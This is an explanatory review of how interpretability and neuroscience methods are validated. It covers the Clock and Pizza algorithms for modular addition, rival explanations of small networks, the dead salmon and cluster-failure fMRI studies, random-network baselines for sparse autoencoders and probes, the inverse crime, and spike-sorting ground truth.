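In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention, so its attention layer couldn't do the multiplication that the identities above require. Both arranged the numbers on circles. The standard network used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock, while the other used a procedure they called the Pizza.

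The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. For the first coordinate,

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the second coordinate is the same with sin(w(a + b)/2) at the end. The average therefore lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of the line depends only on a + b. The network can work out the answer from the "pizza slice" that contains the average. But the distance from the centre depends on a − b, and it carries over into the score:

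|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The difference is easy to see on a 12-hour clock. The table gives the score of the correct answer, 8, for four sums.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite. These pairs differ from circle to circle, so using several circles helps. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

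To distinguish the two procedures, they measured the standard deviation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, then divided it by the standard deviation among all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the score depends mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza, and higher if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

A second test slightly changes the points that represent a and b and compares the effects. The effects are the same in the Pizza, which uses only the average of the two points, but usually differ in the Clock, which multiplies their coordinates. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 99% and the standard one 33%.

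The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores on each of three isolated circles. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though it was wrong. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have attributed the remaining variation to noise.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that didn't use circles. Knowing what function a network computed was not enough to determine how it computed it, as with the recurrent networks that learned the same task in different ways.

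### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) think the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. To add 7 and 12 modulo 15, one can add them modulo 3, which gives 1, and modulo 5, which gives 4. The answer is 4, the only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders.

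A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar but approximate. Each unit responds to a set of answers close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one supported by units on all the circles. They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the networks compute the same function from pairs of points to a single point but through different intermediate steps.

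The earlier distinction still holds despite these results, because Zhong and colleagues' tests separate the two kinds of network. Which description is more useful depends on the question. Finding which sums produce a network's least confident answers requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, but predicting how many circles a new network will use may not.

Algorithms can also look different because of the mathematics the analyst chooses. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture comes from analysing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their positions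 in this list. When the numbers are analysed in this order, only a few frequencies appear, and the network's method reduces to addition.

### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the combined one.

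Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. To score a candidate answer z, it combines shuffles x and y, then undoes z. It measures how close the result is to doing nothing by taking the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. With the simplest matrices for shuffles, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. It is 5 for the correct answer and 3 for one that differs from it by a single swap.

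*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposes that the same kind of network finds the answer by elimination. In this explanation, each unit is tied to a family of shuffles called a coset, such as those that move card 2 to fourth place. The unit is inactive when the combined shuffle belongs to the family. Otherwise it is usually active and raises the scores of shuffles outside the family. Together, many such units give the correct answer the highest score.

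Evidence supported both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues found that each unit's weights could be built from the entries of a single irreducible representation, a set of matrices that can't be broken down into smaller ones. Stander and colleagues found that the weights were nearly constant within cosets, and their interventions gave results consistent with their explanation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both explanations were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't worked out how the units multiply matrices when each unit only adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. The coset explanation left many choices of weights open, including some that would make the network perform badly. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew didn't fit the coset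 explanation, the results again appeared to support it. Passing the interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

### Proving performance from an explanation

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should make it possible to prove, without trying every input, that the network performs well. Their procedure builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in that network and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 6, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the test is inconclusive for that pair of shuffles. The share of pairs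 that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five cards. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took 2.2 seconds per network and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

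They then found a structure both earlier groups had missed. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners, and each unit's weights depend on a pair of these points. Units with this structure have both properties the earlier groups had observed, so each group had described part of the mechanism.

The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first representation needs at least 5 points and the second at least 10, so their complete circuits need at least 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 units, respectively.

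A proof based on this explanation took 0.75 seconds on average. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but almost nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45% of all the networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways, although every network had the two properties observed earlier. Checks on individual units had missed these departures.

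However, a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. Someone has to turn the informal explanation into a calculation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset explanation may be more pessimistic than necessary. Stander and colleagues could still be right about cosets despite the 0%, which means only that nobody has turned their explanation into a useful guarantee.

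### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests. They trained networks on logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

The study examined two common strategies for explaining a network. In the first, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then interpret its units. In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate values. They test whether units carry these values by copying the units' activity from one run of the network into another.

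Exclusive-or (XOR) tests whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm for it checks two conditions, "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both conditions are true. With inputs 0 and 1, the output is 1. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher can take the unit that supposedly carries "not both" and give it the activity it has when both inputs are 1. "At least one" is still true but "not both" is now false, so the network's output should change to 0. An explanation passes if every such swap has the predicted effect.

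Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that did the task perfectly in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two algorithms by swapping activity in the network. Both passed, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Two units in its first hidden layer, P and Q, are most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. To read a unit as a logic gate, the researcher must choose a cut-off above which the unit counts as on. For P, a cut-off of −0.003 gives "not both" and one of 0.321 gives "neither". Q can also be read as either gate.

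| Inputs on | Activity of P and Q | P as "not both", Q as "neither" | P as "neither", Q as "not both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| One | Middle | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Both | Low | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In both readings, the output is 1 when the two labels differ, so both fit every input. But if an experimenter set P to its middle level and Q to its low level, a state that no input produces, the first reading would predict an output of 1 and the second an output of 0.

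These are two of 24 interpretations of that circuit, which is one of 59 circuits that worked. Part of the ambiguity comes from forcing graded activity into two categories. A researcher could avoid choosing between the two interpretations by saying that both units respond to the number of active inputs.

Swapping activity was a more selective test. Only four of 56 logical formulas for XOR passed in this network, with 12 placements between them. All 12 placements use Q to separate "both" from "not both", which seems to favour the second reading above. Two of the four formulas, "at least one, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", are rewordings of each other and occupy the same units. But even a single formula fitted in more than one place, so rewording can't account for all the ambiguity.

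Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity.

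### Living with several explanations

One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and show how to change it, a researcher can use any of them. Critics of one interpretability method said that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders made the same kind of argument in response, saying that the resulting explanations were still good for prediction and control.

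This reply works as long as the explanations agree on everything the researcher wants to use them for. The two readings of P and Q agree on every input, but an engineer who planned to edit one of those units would need to know which reading was right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that a network has a single true explanation in its internal computations. They hold that a good account should match the network's activity at every layer, not just its output. They argue that such an account is very probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence, and they suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example. But Méloux and colleagues' counts show that such coincidences are common in tiny networks, at least when an account only has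 to match which of two categories each unit's activity falls into. The argument is stronger for accounts that make precise numerical predictions.

### Adding stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, because a competing explanation may need only one more unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a stricter standard, in which a circuit must be necessary for the behaviour as well as sufficient. But when several pathways back each other up, this standard may reject all of them.

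Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of axioms that check an explanation step by step. The researcher provides one function that translates the network's activity into the explanation's terms and another that translates back. Four axioms can then be tested on sample inputs:

1. After each step, the explanation run from the start agrees with the network.
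2. Each step of the explanation agrees with the network when it starts from the network's own previous state.
3. Replacing the network's first steps with the explanation's rarely changes the final answer.
4. Replacing any single step rarely changes the final answer.

The first and third axioms matter because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence similar to what the second and fourth axioms require, but not the other two.

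Nanda and colleagues' explanation passed all four tests. But its intermediate values are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two values count as equal. For the second step, they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, and the explanation matched the network perfectly. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the two never matched at that step. The explanation therefore accurately describes what matters for the answer, but not everything in the network's activity.

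The axioms can also favour different explanations of the same network. Palumbo and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be true. They found 34 units that respond to whether the formula is true under particular combinations of values. In a simple explanation, each unit has a list of combinations and switches on if any of them makes the formula true. A more detailed explanation describes each unit with a decision tree. The table shows upper limits on the error rates of both explanations.

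| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which units are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the final answer when it replaces those steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The decision trees describe the units more accurately, but the simple lists better preserve the network's answers. A researcher who checked only the answers would have chosen the less accurate description.

### How much the translation may do

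All these tests depend on which translations between the network and the explanation are allowed. A unit that stores x and one that stores 1/x contain the same information, and Palumbo and colleagues note that their axioms can't distinguish explanations that differ only in this way unless they restrict the translations, for example to linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes. This is possible because a sufficiently powerful translation can do the computing itself.

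Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that don't. It reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable used in its computation in a non-linear form. That makes the assumption reasonable for language models, though researchers who look only for linear forms would have trouble finding an exception. *Position* (2026) recommends that interpretability papers state such assumptions. A common one is that a circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour. The paper notes that the study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John didn't say whether its circuit included every such pathway.

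Méloux and colleagues tested mostly tiny networks, but their one larger test suggests that larger networks don't have fewer rival explanations. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for rival explanations in pretrained language models that were answering ordinary questions. It tested every subset of a small group of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

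## Systems known to lack the effect: a dead salmon and random networks

Explaining even a tiny network takes a lot of work, and several explanations may fit. Ground truth is easier to get from null systems, which lack the effect a method is meant to detect. Testing a method on many of them gives its false-positive rate, which serves as a baseline for its findings elsewhere. If a method found a "grammar circuit" in 90% of trained language models and in 88% of models with random weights, finding one in a new model would mean very little.

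### The salmon in the scanner

An fMRI analysis usually tests each voxel of the brain separately. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that early studies commonly used a threshold of 0.001, which means that a voxel where nothing is happening has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. In 10,000 independent tests, chance alone produces an average of

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false positives, and the probability of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false positive at 5%, each of the 10,000 tests needs a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005.

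Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest, and they looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs. At a threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

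Chance would produce about eight false positives in 8,064 tests. The researchers had blurred the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared much of their noise and false positives tended to come in clumps. The analysis ignored groups of fewer than three voxels, but this gives little protection against clumped errors.

Bennett and colleagues then tried two corrections. One limits the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported voxels that are false positives. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. In the later journal version, they report that 60% to 75% of the 2008 fMRI papers they checked in five journals had corrected for multiple tests, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

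One dead salmon can't show how often a corrected analysis gives wrong results. It is also an easy null system because it lacks the pulse, breathing and most of the movement that add noise to scans of living people.

### Imaginary tasks

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used scans of living people who had rested in the scanner with no task. They invented task timings, analysed the scans as if people had been doing the task, and combined randomly chosen people into groups. Some analyses tested whether a group responded to the invented task, and others whether two groups responded differently. Any significant result was a false positive, so a method with a 5% limit should have produced one in 5% of analyses. They ran 3 million group analyses with the programs SPM, FSL and AFNI and with a permutation test.

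The programs stayed within the limit when they tested voxels individually, but most researchers avoid that method because it misses too many real effects. They usually test clusters instead. The program first keeps every voxel that passes a lenient threshold, then checks whether any cluster of these voxels is too big to be due to chance.

| Method | Analyses with a false positive (target 5%) |
|---|---|
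| Single voxels | 5% or fewer |
| Clusters, first threshold 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters, first threshold 0.01 | Mostly 20–40%, at worst 70% |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | About 5% |

The failure is another case of model mismatch. The programs calculated how large a chance clump can be using a model in which the correlation between two voxels' noise falls with distance along a bell curve and the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more correlated than this and the smoothness varies, so chance produces larger clumps than the model predicts. The permutation test doesn't need these assumptions because, when comparing two groups, it repeatedly reassigns people to the groups at random and measures how large the clumps get.

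### From 40,000 studies to 3,500

The paper originally said that its results cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (Brown and Behrmann, 2017) describes how the press reported this claim and blamed a software bug. AFNI did have a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years, but fixing it reduced the error rate in one example only from 31.0% to 27.1%.

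Nichols regretted the number and offered a rough replacement in NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that tested clusters, and the share of those with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols rounded the result to 3,500. The journal at first refused to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The same figures imply that about 13,000 papers did not correct for multiple tests, so the problem shown by the salmon scan may have affected more papers than the faulty cluster tests.

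Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, replied in *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017) that the paper was unnecessarily alarmist because it emphasised the highest error rate instead of the typical ones. Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting 70% had given too pessimistic a picture. Flandin and Friston argued in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that cluster tests fail only with a low first threshold, and that this was already well known. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues added in a commentary also called *Cluster failure* (2017) that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans.

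In *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI* (2017), Kessler and colleagues used scans of people doing real tasks to suggest how to interpret older studies. They judged nearly all clusters found with a first threshold of 0.001 to be trustworthy. With a first threshold of 0.01, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 were consistently trustworthy.

Another objection was that the resting scans might not be a true null system. Everyone in a group had the same imaginary task timings, so a "false" positive could reflect something people really did at the same moments. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) gave each person different random timings, and the error rates didn't fall.

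They also investigated why the permutation test's error rate had sometimes exceeded 5% when it tested a single group, especially with scans from Oulu in Finland. The scans contained no response to a task, but in several people the signal near a large vein at the top of the brain matched the imaginary task, so an analysis could mistake it for a response. The error rate returned to about 5% after they trained software to remove such artefacts from the Oulu scans and tested for decreases in activity as well as increases.

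### Plausible features in random transformers

Researchers can easily make a null system from an artificial network by replacing its trained weights with random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, corresponds to one concept, such as legal terminology.

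Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on versions of them with random weights. To score 100 features from each autoencoder, they had a separate language model read passages that activated a feature and write an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature had responded to highlighted words in other passages.

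In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between the two versions was wider in smaller models. A control that gave each token (a word or part of a word) a new random code every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give high scores to everything.

The control also suggests why random networks score well. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose that an embedding x combines a few underlying features, such as "is a verb" and "is about food":

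x = Dz

Here z says how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero, and D gives each feature's direction in the network's activity. Multiplying x by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Heap and colleagues use toy models to argue that a random network keeps the same few features present in its input but changes their directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. They also found signs that random networks can make activity sparser than the input. They don't know which effect explains their main result.

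So the features in a random transformer may be real, unlike the salmon's response. An explanation such as "responds to the word *serendipitous*" could be accurate. But a high score would not show that the network had learned the feature in training, because the feature may already have been present in the input.

### Telling trained and random networks apart

Other measures do separate the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

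H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. But entropy was also high in the control with meaningless codes, so a high value isn't enough to identify an abstract concept.

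Reproducibility is another possible test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting weights and checked which features reappeared. Features from a version of GPT-2 with random weights scored well on automatic interpretation but didn't reappear.

The problem may also be specific to certain methods. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained language models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions of them scored between 0.60 and 0.68. None of 175 features reached 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that survive the random weights, much as Heap and colleagues suggest.

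In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the autoencoder partly random instead of randomizing the model. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

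They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoder's parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's output, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The restricted autoencoders weren't completely random, because their other parts could still learn, and one version allowed each feature's direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, standard scores that hardly change under these restrictions can't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

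### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network would do as well. To test this, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, then calculates

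p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Signs Were Always There* used only one random version of each model, so the smallest possible p for each would be 0.5. But it found a similar gap in three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

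The paper applied this test to probes that read information from a network's activity, using 100 random networks for each task.

| Information to read | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Every layer better | Only middle layers significantly better |
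| Latitude and longitude of named places | Every layer better | Final layers significantly better |

Correcting for multiple tests, which was enough for the salmon, wouldn't change the first row much, because the probes really can decode a review's sentiment from both trained and random networks. Successful probing therefore isn't evidence that the trained network learned to represent sentiment, though the network may have done so.

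The right null system depends on the question. In the test with place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings because the aim was to measure what the later layers add. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers increased it slightly. Randomising the embeddings too would have attributed to the later layers information that the embeddings already contained. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, and each tests a different alternative explanation.

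Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. For example, the Clock formula that Zhong and colleagues fitted to a Pizza network would probably have passed it easily, despite being wrong.

The paper therefore recommends that researchers specify what questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. In a study of circuits, the candidate explanations might be all of the network's subnetworks, and the questions might be what the network outputs when everything outside a subnetwork is removed. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over those questions. Researchers should report how large that error is and how much the explanation varies with the data or starting weights. If the explanation isn't identifiable, they should report every explanation that fits.

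Some researchers may object that they need better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It accepts that researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, and asks them to state their choices so that readers can judge those choices.

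## How to make a test on a known system informative

Researchers test a method on a chip or a simulated network to learn how far to trust it on a brain or a language model. Extending the test result to a brain or a language model requires an argument, and its premises are different when the method fails the test than when it passes.

### From a known system to an unknown one

Imagine a method that counts the teams of neurons in a brain region by grouping cells whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers try it on part of a simulated chip that contains five separate circuits, and it reports one large group. To conclude that it would also fail on a brain, they need three premises:

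1. The method gave the wrong answer for the chip.
2. The method was at fault, rather than the data or the way the researchers used it.
3. The chip is no harder for this method than the brain is.

The chip is easier to analyze than a brain in most ways, since it has no noise and the researchers can record every part. But its clock makes all five circuits switch in step, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on correlation. The method's failure on the chip is therefore little reason to doubt it in the brain region, unless something there has a similar effect, such as changes in alertness that drive the whole region's activity up and down together.

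Suppose the method correctly reports five groups in a simulated network with five teams. This is evidence that the method works only if a faulty method would probably have given a wrong answer. It isn't evidence if the analyst had to specify the number of groups, or if the method reports five groups whatever the data. Researchers can check for this by running the method on networks with two teams, nine teams and none. The simulated network also has to be at least as hard to analyse with the method as the brain is. If each simulated neuron belongs to one team but real neurons belong to several, the success may not carry over to the brain.

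One clear failure shows that a method can mislead, but only many successes can show that it rarely does. A method that fails on 45% of systems still has about a 5% chance of passing five independent tests. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, researchers would need 59 passes in a row.

People who dislike a result often object that the test system differs from the brain, for example because brains evolved. Lindsay replies that if an artificial network meets all of a method's stated requirements, this objection must rest on an unstated assumption about why the method works on brains. Researchers can then state the assumption and test it. Someone might object, for instance, that the usual training algorithm adjusts every connection using information from the whole network, while a synapse in the brain has only local information. Researchers could train networks with local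 learning rules and see whether the method works better on them.

### The inverse crime

A test is too easy if it uses data generated with the same assumptions that the method makes, because the method then only has to undo its own calculation. Researchers who work on inverse problems, which involve reasoning back from measurements to their causes, call this an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the term to a textbook by David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned that the practice leads to "trivial inversion".

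Wirgin shows the effect with a method that assumes a straight-line relationship when the true one is curved. To put this in terms of neurons, suppose a dye makes a neuron glow when it is active, and an analyst wants to work out the neuron's activity φ from the brightness d. The analyst assumes that

d = 10φ

but the dye actually follows

d = 10φ + 4φ²

The analyst divides the brightness by 10, so the relative error is 0.4φ.

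| True activity | Estimate from data simulated with the analyst's formula | Estimate from the real dye | Error with the real dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.216 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.056 | 32% |

An analyst who tested the method only on the first kind of data would report perfect accuracy. Adding random noise to the simulation would make it look more realistic but would not expose the problem, because averaging many measurements would still recover the true values. Averaging measurements made with the real dye would still give the wrong values, and the analyst would become more certain of them.

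Wirgin nevertheless thinks the inverse crime is sometimes worth committing, because it can reveal that a problem has more than one solution. Suppose someone bounces a wave off a mirror to work out its position from the reflection. Even if the method's model of reflection is exactly right, positions half a wavelength apart give identical measurements. With a 10-centimetre wave, the mirror could be at its true position or any multiple of 5 centimetres from it. A second measurement with a 14-centimetre wave allows multiples of 7 centimetres. Only the true position and those at multiples of 35 centimetres from it fit both measurements, so a rough idea of where the mirror is will be enough to identify the true position.

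A test that shares the method's assumptions is therefore informative when the method fails. If a method can't find the answer when all its assumptions hold, it is unlikely to work on a real system. Wirgin also argues that anyone who wants accurate results shouldn't use unconnected models, since the error grows with the difference between them. That is true of the test score, but the score is only useful if it predicts how the method will do on real data, and nobody knows the exact formula that produced the real data.

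*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface, accepts testing a method on data simulated with the method's own model as a natural first step. For later tests, it recommends generating the data with an independent model. At the very least, the simulation should divide the object into a much finer mesh than the method uses, and that mesh should not be a subdivision of the method's own.

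*AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a method to reconstruct hidden structures from scattered waves, using data from one numerical solver, then tested it on data from less precise solvers. This checks whether the method depends on quirks of the first solver, but it can't reveal an error in the physical equations, because all the solvers approximate the same equations.

Another defence is that a shared model may inflate every method's score without changing which method is best. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compared ways of measuring a network's errors during training, and made its blurred test images with the same process as its training images. It acknowledges that this could be an inverse crime, but reports that the ranking held when the amount of blur changed. The defence works if the mismatch hurts all the methods about equally, but not if only one of them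 shares an assumption with the test data, as when Yoon's graph network, which assumed that connections were equally strong in both directions, was tested on a ring where they were.

### How spike sorting finds its ground truth

An electrode in brain tissue picks up spikes from many neurons at once. Spike sorting assigns each spike to a neuron, largely by the spike's shape and which electrodes detect it. Large-scale recordings depend on spike sorting, so its developers have worked hard to find data in which the correct assignments are known.

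| Test data | How researchers know the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | A second electrode, inside or touching one neuron, records that neuron's spikes directly | Usually only one known neuron per recording |
| Hybrid | They add artificial spikes at known times to a real recording | They can add only a few neurons without changing the recording's character |
| Simulated | They generate the whole recording | The result depends on the simulator's assumptions |

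Paired recordings are the best protection against an inverse crime, because no one has to model the tissue or the noise, but they are hard to make. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* describes a dataset in which experimenters targeted 43 neurons in anaesthetised rats. Only 21 produced clear spikes on the electrodes outside the cell, and only 10 of those had spikes larger than 50 microvolts. Because of this difficulty, *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* uses hybrid recordings, which keep the real noise and electrode drift. However, researchers may need to repeat the sorting many times to detect a difference between two methods.

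Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, ran ten sorting programs on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known neurons in total. Two of their scores are

precision = correct spikes / all spikes assigned to the neuron

recall = correct spikes / all spikes the neuron fired

If a neuron fires 100 spikes and a program assigns it 120, of which 90 are correct, precision is 75% and recall is 90%.

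Precision was generally much lower than recall on paired recordings, but often higher than recall on simulated ones. Magland and colleagues take this as a sign that even sophisticated simulations may not yet reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real tissue. Low precision mixes one neuron's spikes into another's record, which can make two neurons seem to interact when they don't. A laboratory that chose its program using simulations alone might underestimate this risk.

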